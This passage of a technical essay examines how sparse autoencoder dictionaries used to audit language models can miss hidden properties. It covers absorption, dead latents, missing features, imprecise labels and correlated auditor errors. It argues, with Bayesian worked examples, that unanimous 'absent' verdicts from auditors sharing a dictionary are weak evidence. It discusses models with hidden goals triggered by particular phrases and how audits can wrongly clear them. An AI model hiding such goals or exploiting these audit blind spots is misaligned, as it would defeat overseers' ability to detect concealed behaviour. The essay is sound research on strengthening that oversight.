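More training text did not help by itself. The Batch TopK score was 0.215 with twice as many tokens and 0.192 with the more varied text of the Pile. The derivation predicts this, since more data does not remove the reward for absorption.

The other remedy builds the hierarchy into the dictionary. In *Tree SAE* (Cao, Nhat and colleagues, 2026), a specific latent can have a general "parent", and can then be active only when that parent is. A tax-law latent whose parent is the law latent could then no longer replace it. Cao and colleagues trained SAEs with about 24,600 latents on layer 5 of GPT-2 small. On absorption, their SAE scored about as well as Matryoshka and clearly better than TopK at every sparsity level they tried. However, they acknowledge that some of the learned parent–child pairs are still unrelated, and the rule can't protect a general latent if its specific counterpart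 has the wrong parent.

These methods help only auditors whose reference dictionary uses them. Replacing an existing reference would also discard its latent numbers and labels, which provide much of the benefit of sharing. A widely used dictionary may therefore stay in use even after researchers know how to train a better one.

### Dead latents

Cao and colleagues' strict hierarchy also produced more *dead latents* than other SAEs have. These latents never, or almost never, become active on the data examined. In an SAE, a latent whose value falls below its threshold on every token contributes nothing to the reconstruction. Ordinary training then provides no signal for changing its weights, so it tends to stay inactive. In a Tree SAE, a latent can also die because its parent is rarely active. Cao and colleagues periodically move such latents to parents that are active more often. In one test,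 this reduced the share of dead latents to almost zero, while without it one layer of the tree ended with 8%.

Developers often add a second loss term that trains dead latents to reconstruct part of the residual, so that their weights are updated. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) note in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* that this term usually involves 512 dead latents at a time and has a weight of 1/32.

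Any count of dead latents depends on how much text researchers use and what kind. Cao and colleagues call a latent dead if it has been inactive for more than 10 million tokens. By that rule, a latent that activates on one token in five million is alive, but an auditor who runs fifty short prompts will probably never see it. A latent for an old programming language could look dead on news articles but activate on code in that language. Researchers who publish a list of dead latents should therefore specify the text they used, and auditors should be wary of discarding those latents before examining a model that does unusual work.

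A dead latent is unused capacity, and because it has no activating examples, auditors can't use it to infer which feature is missing. In Jin and colleagues' comparison, about 3,000 of OrtSAE's latents (4.61%) were dead, compared with about 40 of Batch TopK's, yet Batch TopK had more than twice as much absorption. A low count of dead latents is therefore poor evidence that a dictionary covers what the model represents.

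Dead latents can contribute to two mistakes. An auditor may treat the dictionary's advertised width as a measure of coverage and trust a negative result too much. An auditor may also rely on a label based on a handful of rare examples, and conclude that the model lacks the property because the latent doesn't activate. If the latent is inactive on almost every input, its inactivity during the audit is almost no evidence that the property is absent.

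### Features that never get a latent

A dictionary has a limited number of latents, and the loss determines which features get one. Suppose a feature appears on a share $p$ of the training tokens, adds a vector of length $m$ to the activation each time, and is at right angles to everything else. Without a latent for it, the average squared error rises by $pm^2$. With a latent, the sparsity penalty rises by $p\lambda$. The latent therefore lowers the loss by

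$$p\,(m^2 - \lambda)$$

If $m^2$ is smaller than $\lambda$, a latent for the feature would raise the loss, so the feature won't get one however wide the dictionary is. Among stronger features, whether one gets a latent depends on how often it occurs. A latent for a feature found on one token in 10,000 lowers the loss a thousand times as much as a latent for an equally strong feature found on one token in 10 million. If a feature never occurs in the training text, $p$ is zero and a latent for it would not lower the loss at all.

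A hidden goal might show only when a particular phrase appears, and the ordinary web text used to train a dictionary may not contain that phrase. Features that appear only after fine-tuning also had no influence on the Gemma Scope dictionaries for base models. Leask and colleagues trained their GPT-2 dictionaries on passages of at most 128 tokens, which are too short to contain a feature that develops only over a long conversation. In each case, an auditor could search every latent, find nothing suspicious and wrongly clear the model.

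To find out what narrower dictionaries miss, Leask and colleagues developed a method called *SAE stitching*. They trained eight dictionaries on the same layer of GPT-2 small, with widths from 768 to 98,304 latents, then added latents from a wider dictionary to a narrower one. If a new latent improved the reconstruction, the narrower dictionary had lacked some of its information. If it made the reconstruction worse, it duplicated information already in the dictionary, and they could replace the similar old latents with the new one.

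Testing every combination would have taken too long, so they sorted latents by direction. They called a latent *novel* if its cosine similarity to every latent in the narrower dictionary was below 0.7. In their second-smallest dictionary, 657 of the 1,536 latents (43%) had no close match in the smallest one. Adding novel latents to the narrower dictionary tended to improve its reconstruction. For example, the wider dictionary had a latent for the phrase "make sure", while the nearest latents in the narrower one had similarities of only about 0.3. When this latent was active, the narrower dictionary's error rose 22%, from 2.70 to 3.29, compared with a 13% rise for the wider dictionary.

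Some of those 657 latents may be novel because of random initialization rather than the extra width, since Paulo and Belrose found many unmatched latents between dictionaries of equal size. But improved reconstruction still means that the narrower dictionary lacked something. The gaps also did not seem to close at any width, as the error fell at every step, from 2.72 at 768 latents to 1.14 at 98,304.

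A wider dictionary can replace latents for general features with latents for their combinations. Suppose a model represents three colours and three shapes. Six latents can describe every coloured shape, with two active at a time. Nine latents, one for each combination, need only one active at a time, so the sparsity penalty favours them if the dictionary has room. An auditor looking for a "blue" latent would find "blue square", "blue circle" and "blue triangle", and might conclude that the model has no general idea of blue. Unlike absorption, which requires one feature to imply another, this can happen with unrelated features.

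Leask and colleagues tested for such combinations with *meta-SAEs*, which are SAEs trained on another SAE's decoder directions instead of a model's activations. They described each direction in a GPT-2 dictionary of 49,152 latents as a sum of about four entries from a list of 2,304. The latent for Albert Einstein broke down into parts for scientists, famous people, astronomy, Germany, electricity and words beginning with a capital E. The latent for the Android operating system included a part for Californian cities.

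Given descriptions of a latent's parts, a language model picked the matching latent from five options 73% of the time, where guessing would give 20%. The parts also resembled latents from a separately trained dictionary of 3,072 latents. This is good evidence that many latents in the wide dictionary are combinations of such parts, but the parts explained only 55% of the variation in the wide dictionary's directions.

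Leask and colleagues conclude that no single dictionary width gives a unique, complete list of features that can't be divided further, and they recommend choosing a width to suit the task. Auditors who share a reference dictionary all use the same width, whatever their task. The dictionary will tend to miss specific features if it is narrow, or spread general features over many latents if it is wide.

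### Features that vanish, and what the residual keeps

A dictionary can also miss a feature even when one of its latents points in exactly the right direction. Models seem to represent more features than their activations have dimensions, so the directions have to overlap, and features that are present together can partly cancel each other out. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) works through the consequences in small cases.

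In a simple example, three features lie in a plane, with directions 120 degrees apart and strengths of 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3. Their sum is the activation $(0.173, 0.3)$. The SAE has three latents with exactly those directions, and each latent's value is the dot product of its direction with the activation, or zero if that is negative. The values are 0.3, 0 and 0, so the SAE misses the two weaker features and recovers less than half the strength of the strongest.

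In another of their examples, two features have opposite directions and strengths of 1.0 and 0.8, and a third, at right angles to both, has strength 0.5. The SAE returns strengths of 0.2, 0 and 0.5, so the strongest feature looks weaker than the weakest one. Many auditors begin with the strongest latents, as Sheshadri and colleagues did, and here they would all start with the weakest feature.

Cui and colleagues prove that the SAE recovers every feature exactly in the limit of extreme sparsity, where two true features are almost never present at once. Published dictionaries typically have dozens of latents active on a token, so real activations probably do not come close to this limit. The proof also uses a simplified SAE, with no offsets or sparsity penalty and the same weights in the encoder and decoder. Real dictionaries may therefore lose more or less than the examples suggest.

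The residual contains any information in the activation that the latents lose. In the first example, the reconstruction is $(0, 0.3)$, so the residual is $(0.173, 0)$. Its squared length is a quarter of the activation's, and it points partly towards the second feature, which vanished from the latents. Similarly, in the stitching experiment on GPT-2, the narrower dictionary's error was larger when "make sure" appeared. At least part of the residual therefore depends on the text's content, and an auditor who reads only latents will miss it. The auditor could train a second dictionary on the residual.

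Features can be missing even when the residual is small. In Cui and colleagues' second example, the residual is zero, but one feature has disappeared and another has lost four fifths of its strength because the two are opposites and had already cancelled out in the activation. No dictionary could distinguish this token from one with a single weak feature, so the auditor would need to look at another layer or test the model's behaviour.

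Overall reconstruction scores reveal little about these problems. In Jin and colleagues' table, the output scores differ by only 0.003 while absorption varies fivefold. Gupte, Zhang and Khalili (2026), in *When Pruning Meets Interpretability*, point out that a score can be 0.99 even when 5% of latents behave incorrectly, if the rest compensate.

They were studying a further way for a shared dictionary to go wrong, which is that the model changes and the dictionary does not. Companies often prune a model before deployment, which means setting many of its weights to zero to make it cheaper to run. An auditor may then use the original model's dictionary on the pruned version. Gupte and colleagues show that the possible increase in reconstruction error depends on the average squared change in the activations:

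$$\varepsilon^2 = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert \Delta W\,x_{\text{in}}\rVert^2$$

Here $\Delta W$ is the change in a layer's weights and $x_{\text{in}}$ is the layer's input. Removing the smallest weights without regard to the inputs did the most damage. Damage was greater in middle layers than in early or late ones, and Cywiński and colleagues chose a middle layer for their audit. The damage can be modest, since Gupte and colleagues found in 2025 that an original dictionary worked only slightly worse on a pruned model than a newly trained dictionary did. But latents that fail in this way can stay inactive when they should activate, or activate on unrelated text.

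### Latents that miss text like their own examples

Auditors usually judge a latent by the texts that activate it. If these texts all concern harmful requests, auditors call it a harmful-request latent and expect it to respond to other harmful requests. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (Tian, Tian and Hu, 2025) tests this expectation by measuring *sensitivity*, which it defines as the probability that a latent becomes active on text similar to its activating examples. Absorption is one cause of low sensitivity.

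For each latent, they collected 15 short activating passages and gave them to a language model, GPT-4.1-mini, which wrote ten new passages with the same meaning or pattern. The latent's sensitivity was the share of new passages that activated it. They left labels out of the process because when a latent fails to activate on text written from a label, either the latent or the label could be the cause.

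The main test used a canonical Gemma Scope dictionary for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, with about a million latents. Of 10,000 sampled latents, 2,061 could be tested, and most did well. But among the 1,347 that looked easiest to interpret, with labels scoring at least 0.9 on an automated test, 82 (about one in sixteen) responded to no more than half of the new passages, where an auditor would expect them to respond, and 23 responded to no more than a fifth.

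The new passages could have been at fault, so people rated them without knowing where they came from. The raters judged 79% of 62 passages that had failed to activate a latent to be indistinguishable from its real examples, compared with 83% of passages that had activated it. The sample was small and one of the researchers helped with the ratings, but these figures are close enough that bad passages are an unlikely explanation.

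Sensitivity also fell as dictionaries became wider. In Gemma Scope, average sensitivity was 0.92 to 0.94 for dictionaries with about 65,000 latents and 0.85 to 0.87 for those with a million. Tian and colleagues found the same trend in seven types of SAE, including Matryoshka SAEs, which were designed to scale better. At a given width, dictionaries with a higher L0 had somewhat higher sensitivity.

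These averages may be too optimistic. Tian and colleagues excluded latents with fewer than 15 activating examples in two million tokens, as well as latents that often stopped activating when the passage was shortened. This removed 51% of the latents at the smaller width and 79% at the larger. Rare latents and those that depend on a long context are therefore largely untested, though an auditor looking for unusual behaviour may need them.

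The result is another false negative. If a latent labelled "harmful requests" responds to only half of them, its failure to activate on a given prompt is weak evidence that the model represented nothing in that prompt as harmful. Running more prompts would help if the misses were random. But if they follow a pattern, as they do under absorption, all auditors who write the same kind of prompt will get the same false negative.

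### How one label misleads everyone who reads it

The latents in Tian and colleagues' test had good label scores because the usual test rarely includes the cases that a latent misses. In the tax-law example, the law latent is inactive on 92% of tokens, and only 2% of all tokens are about tax law. If a tester picks ten inactive tokens at random, the chance that any of them is about tax law is about one in five. The label "law" will therefore nearly always pass, even though the latent misses tax law. Jin and colleagues' table is consistent with this, since dictionaries with very different amounts of absorption have almost identical label scores. The highest label score in their experiments, 0.987, came from a deliberately weakened version of their method whose output score had dropped to 0.844.

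Tian and colleagues also discovered by accident that some automatic labels were too general and imprecise. In early experiments, they added automatic labels to the instructions for writing new passages. The resulting passages were less likely to activate the latents, and the researchers noticed the problem with the labels when they read samples.

What goes wrong in an audit depends on how the label is wrong:

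- If the label is too broad, auditors take silence as evidence of absence in cases the latent never covered.
- If the label is too narrow, auditors who search the labels for a topic don't find the latent. One that responds to deception in general might have the label "spy novels" because its strongest examples came from fiction.
- If the label describes only the strongest activations, weak ones can cause false positives. Cao and colleagues found a latent that mainly responds to words about time, such as "today" and "morning", but is also weakly active on political words such as "Republican". An auditor who counted any activation above zero would report that a political text was about time.
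- Some latents may have no useful label at all. Another of Cao and colleagues' latents was active on 20% of tokens and had no meaning they could identify. A confident label for it would produce false positives all over a transcript.

Auditors who write their own labels may avoid some of these errors, but they will probably repeat many of them if they all use similar language models and the same strongest examples. Suppose they all rely on a published label instead, which for the law latent is "legal topics". One auditor searches for "legal" and selects the latent, and another uses it to check a model that gives tax advice. A third reruns the standard label test, which the label passes for the reasons above. Their results look like independent support for the label, but none of them has checked whether the latent responds to a prompt about tax law.

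## How much is agreement worth as evidence when errors are shared?

A unanimous verdict of "absent" is strong evidence only if at least one auditor would probably have reported the property had it been there. A worked example shows how much this depends on the dictionary. Its inputs are assumptions chosen for easy arithmetic, not measurements of any real dictionary:

- 10% of models have the hidden property, so that is its probability before any audit.
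- If a model has the property, there is a 0.20 chance that the dictionary hides it, through absorption or another defect, from everyone who uses that dictionary.
- If the property is visible, each auditor still misses it with probability 0.10, independently of the others.
- No auditor reports the property in a model that lacks it.

### Higher agreement without higher accuracy

An auditor finds the property if the dictionary shows it and the auditor notices it:

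$$0.80 \times 0.90 = 0.72$$

Each auditor therefore finds 72% of real cases, whether the dictionary is shared or private, provided that both kinds hide the property equally often.

Suppose two auditors have fully independent dictionaries, so that what one hides gives no clue to what the other hides. On a model with the property, they agree if both find it or both miss it:

$$0.72^2 + 0.28^2 = 0.518 + 0.078 \approx 0.60$$

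If they share a dictionary, they always agree when it hides the property. When it doesn't, they agree if both notice or both slip:

$$0.20 \times 1 + 0.80 \times (0.90^2 + 0.10^2) = 0.20 + 0.656 \approx 0.86$$

Sharing a dictionary raises the auditors' agreement on real cases from 60% to 86% without making either auditor more accurate. The share of cases that both find and the share that both miss each rise by 13 percentage points, so half of the extra agreement is on the wrong answer.

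A second opinion is also worth less when auditors share a dictionary. If the first auditor has missed a real case, a second with an independent dictionary finds it 72% of the time. With the shared dictionary, the second finds it only $0.80 \times 0.10 \times 0.90 / 0.28$, or 26%, of the time, because the dictionary hides most of the cases the first auditor missed. *Two-test algorithms for infectious disease diagnosis* gives the general rule for medical tests: if two tests are positively dependent, the second is less sensitive among people who tested negative on the first.

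### When every auditor says "absent"

Let $q_n$ be the probability that all $n$ auditors miss a property that is really there. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the model has the property after $n$ verdicts of "absent" is

$$\frac{0.10\,q_n}{0.10\,q_n + 0.90}$$

The 0.90 has no multiplier because auditors always say "absent" when the property is absent. After one auditor says "absent", $q_1 = 0.28$ and the probability that the property is present is $0.028/0.928$, or 3.0%.

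On a shared dictionary, all five auditors miss the property if the dictionary hides it or if all five slip:

$$q_5 = 0.20 + 0.80 \times 0.10^5 = 0.200008$$

The remaining probability is $0.0200/0.9200$, or 2.2%. Adding more auditors barely lowers it, because they only shrink the second term, which is already negligible.

With fully independent dictionaries, $q_5 = 0.28^5 = 0.0017$, and the remaining probability is $0.00017/0.90017$, or 0.02%. With the shared dictionary, the same five unanimous verdicts leave a probability more than 100 times as high.

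Suppose 100 of 1,000 models have the property, and the shared dictionary hides it in 20 of those 100. One auditor clears 928 models, including 28 that have the property. Five auditors agree in clearing about 920, including the 20 in which the dictionary hides the property.

### Separate work can still produce shared errors

The 0.02% comes from multiplying five miss rates together, which is valid only if the dictionaries fail independently. Engineers once made the same assumption about N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program separately, all the versions run at once, and the system uses the majority's output. If the versions fail independently, joint failures should be extremely rare.

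Knight and Leveson (1986) tested whether separately written programs fail independently in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Nine students at Virginia and eighteen at Irvine each wrote a program from the same specification for a simplified anti-missile system, which had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. The researchers told the students not to discuss the work with one another, and each program had to pass its own set of 200 acceptance tests. They then ran all 27 programs on a million random cases and compared the outputs with those of another version that had already run on several million.

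Of the 27 programs, 23 were right on more than 99.9% of cases, including six that never failed. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 cases, about ten times the 126 or so expected from their individual failure rates if failures were independent. On two cases, eight programs failed at once. One Virginia program and one Irvine program failed together 325 times, when their separate failure rates would predict about two.

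About half of the faults occurred in more than one program. Four programmers assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles was equivalent to comparing the angles, but the results can differ in borderline cases when precision is limited. Others forgot that three points on a line can form an angle of 180 degrees as well as zero. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem are harder for everyone. They also suggest that testing removes one-off mistakes more readily than common ones, so the surviving faults are disproportionately shared.

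Knight and Leveson warn that their result comes from one small application. It suggests that N-version programming may be less reliable than independence predicts, not that it is useless. Some proponents disputed the experiment, and in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused them of making inaccurate statements about it. For auditors, the experiment bears most directly on separately trained dictionaries, whose developers may work apart and still use the same kind of network, loss and training text.

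To include this in the worked example, suppose that 0.15 of the 0.20 comes from a cause common to the whole method, which hides the property in every dictionary at once. In the other 0.85 of cases, each dictionary hides it separately with some probability $a$. The total must still be 0.20:

$$0.15 + 0.85\,a = 0.20, \qquad a \approx 0.059$$

When the common cause is absent, an auditor misses the property with probability $0.059 + 0.941 \times 0.10 \approx 0.153$. All five miss it with probability

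$$q_5 = 0.15 + 0.85 \times 0.153^5 \approx 0.1501$$

and the remaining probability is $0.0150/0.9150$, or 1.6%. Training five dictionaries instead of one has lowered it only from 2.2% to 1.6%. How much of the real risk is common to the method is a question for experiments on dictionaries.

| Auditors who all say "absent" | One shared dictionary | Separate dictionaries with a common cause | Fully independent dictionaries |
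|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0% | 3.0% | 3.0% |
| 2 | 2.3% | 1.9% | 0.9% |
| 5 | 2.2% | 1.6% | 0.02% |
| 10 | 2.2% | 1.6% | 0.00003% |

The lowest figures in the last column would be very hard to justify by testing. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments can't establish independence between program versions when the required failure rate is extremely low. Auditors face a milder version of this problem. Five independent auditors should all miss about one real case in 580. Even if at least one auditor succeeded on each of AuditBench's 56 models, the true joint miss rate could still be about 5%. The evidence would support a remaining probability of about 0.6% rather than 0.02%.

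### Why kappa cannot show the difference

Researchers often report agreement as Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement that two people would reach by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected if each auditor kept the same share of "present" verdicts but assigned them at random. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance.

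In the worked example, each auditor says "present" for 7.2% of all models, so $p_e = 0.072^2 + 0.928^2 = 0.866$. With independent dictionaries, the auditors agree on 96.0% of models, which gives a kappa of 0.70. With a shared dictionary, they agree on 98.6%, which gives a kappa of 0.89. Correcting for chance does not remove the effect of the shared error, because the correction accounts only for how often each auditor says "present", not for why they say it about the same models.

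*Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* (2025) reports the same effect in a simulation where two observers sorted 1,000 samples into ten classes, with random noise in their judgements. Giving both observers the same bias towards certain classes raised their kappa.

A careful reader might hope to spot the problem by looking at the full table of verdicts. That fails too, because a quite different situation produces exactly the same table. Suppose that only 8% of models have the property, nothing is ever hidden, and each auditor independently finds 90% of real cases:

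| Verdicts of two auditors | Shared dictionary: 10% have the property, each auditor finds 72% | Independent errors: 8% have the property, each auditor finds 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Both "present" | 6.48% | 6.48% |
| One of each | 1.44% | 1.44% |
| Both "absent" | 92.08% | 92.08% |

Kappa is 0.89 in both situations, and any other statistic computed from these verdicts would also be the same. Adding auditors does not help tell the situations apart, since auditors give the same verdict on a property none of them can see as on one that isn't there. But after five verdicts of "absent", the chance that the property is present is 2.2% in the first situation and less than one in a million in the second.

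*An Iterative, Frequentist Approach for Latent Class Analysis* measures dependence between two medical tests by comparing how often both are right with the product of their known accuracies. In the worked example, two auditors who share a dictionary both find the property in 64.8% of the models that have it. If their errors were independent, the expected rate would be $0.72^2$, or 51.8%. The 13-point excess indicates a shared cause, but calculating it requires knowing which models have the property.

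Kappa also depends on how common the property is, even when the auditors' error rates stay the same (Walter and Irwig, 1988, *Estimation of Test Error Rates, Disease Prevalence and Relative Risk*). If half of the models had the property instead of a tenth, kappa for the auditors with independent dictionaries would fall from 0.70 to 0.56.

### Medical tests without a perfect reference

Medical researchers often have to judge a new test without knowing for certain who is ill. Hui and Walter (1980), in *Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests*, showed that the test's error rates can sometimes still be estimated. Their method applies two tests to everyone in two populations where the disease is not equally common. The six unknowns are each test's false positive and false negative rates and the prevalence in each population. In each population, people fall into four groups according to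 their two results, which gives three independent proportions. Two populations give six, just enough to solve for the unknowns.

The solution requires the two tests to make independent errors among patients with the same true disease status. Hui and Walter thought this reasonable for tests with "unrelated bases", such as an X-ray and a blood test. Their example used two skin tests for tuberculosis, the Mantoux and the Tine, which seem more closely related. They combined results for 555 people in a school district with results for 1,322 people at a sanatorium and estimated that the tests missed 3.4% and 3.1% of cases. Among 362 patients with culture-confirmed tuberculosis, the tests missed 3.0% and 3.3%. The independence assumption seems to have been harmless here, but showing this required a different kind of evidence, the cultures.

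Vacek studied the effect of dependent errors on this design in 1985. Walter and Irwig report that positive dependence generally made the estimated error rates too low and could bias the estimated prevalence in either direction. The auditors who share a dictionary would be a severe case. If they examined two groups of models, with the property present in 10% of one and 50% of the other, the Hui–Walter method would estimate that each auditor missed 10% of real cases instead of the true 28%. It would also estimate the prevalences as 8% and 40%, and its model would fit the verdicts perfectly.

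With three auditors, a single group of models provides enough data for a similar estimate. Suppose two auditors share a dictionary, the third has an independent one, and each has a true miss rate of 28%. An estimate that assumes independent errors would put the miss rate at 10% for the pair and 28% for the third auditor, and would give the third a false alarm rate of about 1.6%. Those "false alarms" are real properties that the shared dictionary hides, so the auditor with the most useful evidence would look like the worst of the three.

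Walter and Irwig describe a possible real case of shared errors, in which three radiologists separately read the chest X-rays of 1,692 asbestos workers, looking for thickening of the lining of the lungs. One reader missed an estimated 36% of cases, and the other two missed about 24% each. The first reader may have been less accurate, but the results were also consistent with the other two making the same mistakes. Torrance (1994), in *Latent Class Analysis of Diagnostic Tests*, found that this kind of bias made dependent observers look better than they were and independent ones look worse.

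Using more tests can sometimes reveal that errors are dependent. In *Defining the True Sensitivity of Culture for the Diagnosis of Melioidosis*, a study of a bacterial infection, all five tests were positive in 69 patients, while a model with independent errors predicted 49. Estimating the dependence is harder, and *Bayesian approaches to modeling the conditional dependence between multiple diagnostic tests* (2001) notes that the classical methods need at least four different tests. Researchers may also rely on their knowledge of how the tests work. *Application of Bayesian modeling for diagnostic assays of Mycobacterium avium subsp. paratuberculosis* does not assume that two versions of one laboratory test err independently, because both measure the same biological process. Similar reasoning applies to two auditors who read the same latents.

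*Understanding the effects of conditional dependence in research studies* (2016) found in simulations that ignoring dependence between tests usually caused little bias, even when a hidden factor had a moderate effect on both tests. The greatest dependence came from a yes-or-no factor with a very strong effect on both. A dictionary that completely hides a property is such a factor, while one that only weakens the relevant latent might do much less harm.

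### When the auditors are language models

The worked example also assumes that the auditors' own slips are independent. This is doubtful when the auditors are language models, as they were for Cywiński and colleagues and in AuditBench. Studies of language models as judges suggest that such slips often coincide.

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven families to classify how pairs of sentences relate, for example whether one contradicts the other. The majority answer of 100 people counted as correct. All nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors were independent. When the models were unanimous, they were right 90.9% of the time, compared with 99.99% expected from independent votes. Some of these errors may be reasonable disagreements, since the sample deliberately included items on which people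 differed. But shuffling each model's errors among items of similar difficulty reduced the average correlation between models' errors from 0.39 to 0.06, so difficulty explains little of the correlation.

A common summary of such results is the effective number of independent judges, where $\bar\rho$ is the average correlation between two judges' errors:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\,\bar\rho}$$

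Kohli found that the nine judges provided about as much evidence as 2.2 independent judges. In the worked example, the errors of two auditors who share a dictionary have a correlation of 0.64 on real cases. Five such auditors therefore provide about as much evidence as 1.4 independent ones, and an unlimited number would provide less than 1.6 would.

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found that ten judges built from five open models provided about as much evidence as 3.5 independent judges. They also tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on choosing the better of two answers. Each was right 91–93% of the time, but they made the same error 7.7 times as often as they would if their errors were independent. Choosing auditors from different companies may therefore do little to reduce shared errors. Mixing these and other leading models with weaker open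 ones roughly doubled the effective number of judges, from 1.9 to 3.8. But the mixed panel's majority was right 91.5% of the time, against 93.3% for the three strong models alone, so auditors need to be competent as well as independent.

These correlations could be lower or higher in audits, where models read latents. Hossain and colleagues recommend estimating shared errors from a small set of examples with trusted answers. They also show why auditors shouldn't count every verdict as a separate observation. In up to 28% of their comparisons, a test that treated all the judges' votes as independent found a significant difference between two systems, while a test that accounted for several votes on the same example did not.

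### Checking "present" and checking "absent"

A shared dictionary can produce shared false alarms too. Suppose that a wrong label makes a latent appear to show the property in 5% of the models that lack it, and that each auditor notices this false sign with the same 0.90 probability as a real one. A verdict of "present" is then right 64% of the time:

$$\frac{0.10 \times 0.80 \times 0.90}{0.10 \times 0.80 \times 0.90 + 0.90 \times 0.05 \times 0.90} = 0.64$$

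If five auditors all say "present", the 0.90 for each auditor cancels in the same way, so the answer is still 64% and their agreement adds no evidence.

But a claimed finding can be tested. If the auditors say that a model conceals a particular fact, someone can design prompts to draw that fact out, or change the latent and see whether the concealment stops. Suppose a model with the property passes such a test 80% of the time and one without it passes 2% of the time. One pass then raises the probability that the model has the property from 64% to about 99%. A wrong label in the shared dictionary does not affect the result if the test measures only the model's behaviour.

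When every auditor misses the same property, none of them has a latent to question or a suspicious passage to follow up. They also can't tell from a verdict of "absent" which of the many possible prompts might bring the property out. Someone could still search the model's behaviour widely, but that would be a new investigation rather than a check of the original finding.

Medicine has a similar imbalance. Walter notes in *Estimation of Test Sensitivity and Specificity* that doctors usually apply the confirming procedure only to people with at least one positive result. Suppose an audit programme did this with the 1,000 models in the original example, where there are no false alarms. Five auditors with the shared dictionary would report about 80 models, and follow-up would confirm every one, but 20 models with the property would remain undetected among the 920 that nobody checked further.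 To estimate how many it had missed, the programme would need to test some of the cleared models by another method.

### What agreement does rule out

Defenders of a shared dictionary can correctly reply that checking for agreement still catches human mistakes. In the worked example, the first auditor misses eight visible cases per 1,000 models, and a second auditor using the same dictionary finds about seven of them.

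Additional auditors help more when each is less reliable. If each missed a visible property with probability 0.40, the chance that it was present would be 5.5% after one verdict of "absent" and 2.3% after five. An individual error rate this high is plausible, given how much label scores changed between random draws of text in van der Ben and colleagues' tests. Engineers have long used redundancy in machines in the same way. *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* accepts that spare hardware protects well against physical wear, which affects parts independently, but says that this does not immediately carry over to design faults in software. An omission in the dictionary is like a design fault because it affects every auditor who uses the dictionary, whereas careless readings occur independently, as wear does.

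The reply also depends on auditors treating disagreement properly. If nine auditors say "absent" and one says "present", a majority vote would clear the model, but under the original assumptions, which rule out false alarms, the one auditor must be right. Even when false alarms are possible, a lone finding deserves a direct test, because it may come from the only auditor who chose the right prompt.

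The strength of the reply depends mainly on the assumed 0.20 probability that the dictionary hid the property. If that probability were 0.01, the remaining probability would fall from 1.2% after one auditor to 0.1% after five, and sharing the dictionary would weaken the evidence only slightly. The studies of absorption and sensitivity measured individual latents, so they don't give this probability for a whole audit, and the auditors' verdicts can't give it either.

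## Would separately trained dictionaries catch what the shared one misses?

A second dictionary exposes an omission only if it differs from the first in whatever caused it. In the worked example, most omissions had a cause common to every dictionary, so even five dictionaries left a remaining probability of 1.6%. That split between common and separate causes was an assumption. Real omissions have four main causes, and each calls for a different kind of second dictionary:

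| Cause of the omission | New seed | New width or L0 | New training text | Different method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance in one training run | Often exposes it | Often, by luck | Often, by luck | Usually |
| Width or L0 | Rarely | Yes, if the new setting suits the feature | Rarely | Usually |
| Training text | No | Only if the text contains the feature | Yes | Yes, given suitable examples |
| The SAE's loss | No | May reduce the problem | No | Usually |

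A "different method" here means an SAE trained with another loss, or a tool that is not an SAE at all.

### Chance in one training run

*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, a 2026 ICML paper from a team at T-Tech, measures how chance affects each individual latent. The team trained 96 TopK SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2's residual stream. Each had 16,384 latents, with 64 active at a time, and learned from the same billion tokens of web text in the same order, so they differed only in their random starting weights.

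The team then picked one SAE as an anchor. For each of its latents, with decoder direction $d_i$, they counted how many of the other 95 SAEs contained a direction with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. The latent's stability is that share:

$$\hat p_i = \frac{1}{95}\sum_{k=1}^{95}\mathbf{1}\Big\{\max_j \cos\big(d_i,\, d_j^{(k)}\big) \ge 0.7\Big\}$$

A latent counted as stable if $\hat p_i$ was at least 0.95, meaning it recurred in 91 or more of the other SAEs, and as unstable if $\hat p_i$ was at most 0.05, meaning it recurred in four or fewer. Average stability was about 0.75. Roughly half of the latents were stable, and 8–10% were unstable. The unstable share fell early in training but levelled off at about 8%, even with ten billion tokens.

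An auditor can use these figures to estimate roughly how many dictionaries they would need. If a latent recurs with probability $p$, the chance that at least one of $n$ new dictionaries contains it is $1-(1-p)^n$. For a latent with $p = 0.75$, two new dictionaries give a 94% chance. When $p = 0.05$, five give only a 23% chance, and the auditor needs 14 to raise it above 50%.

The type of SAE makes a large difference. The team compared five types on the same layer of GPT-2, and these are the results at similar L0:

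| SAE | L0 | Variance explained | Unstable latents | Stable latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with an L1 penalty | 62 | 0.833 | 0.3% | 81.0% |
| HierarchicalTopK | 64 | 0.876 | 2.8% | 71.6% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 0.884 | 3.4% | 62.0% |
| BatchTopK | 64 | 0.892 | 9.7% | 52.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 9.8% | 52.2% |

Variance explained is the share of the variation in activations that the reconstruction captures. HierarchicalTopK trains one dictionary to reconstruct well at several sparsity levels at once. In this comparison, the SAEs with fewer unstable latents also reconstructed activations less well.

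The team also trained TopK SAEs on three layers each of GPT-2, Pythia 160M and Gemma 2 2B, with up to 65,536 latents. The unstable share never exceeded 4.2% on Gemma, but on layer 7 of Pythia it rose from 6% to 47% when the width quadrupled. The Gemma and JumpReLU results are encouraging for the Gemma Scope dictionaries, which use JumpReLU. But the team tested JumpReLU only on GPT-2, and Gemma Scope includes much wider dictionaries than the ones tested here.

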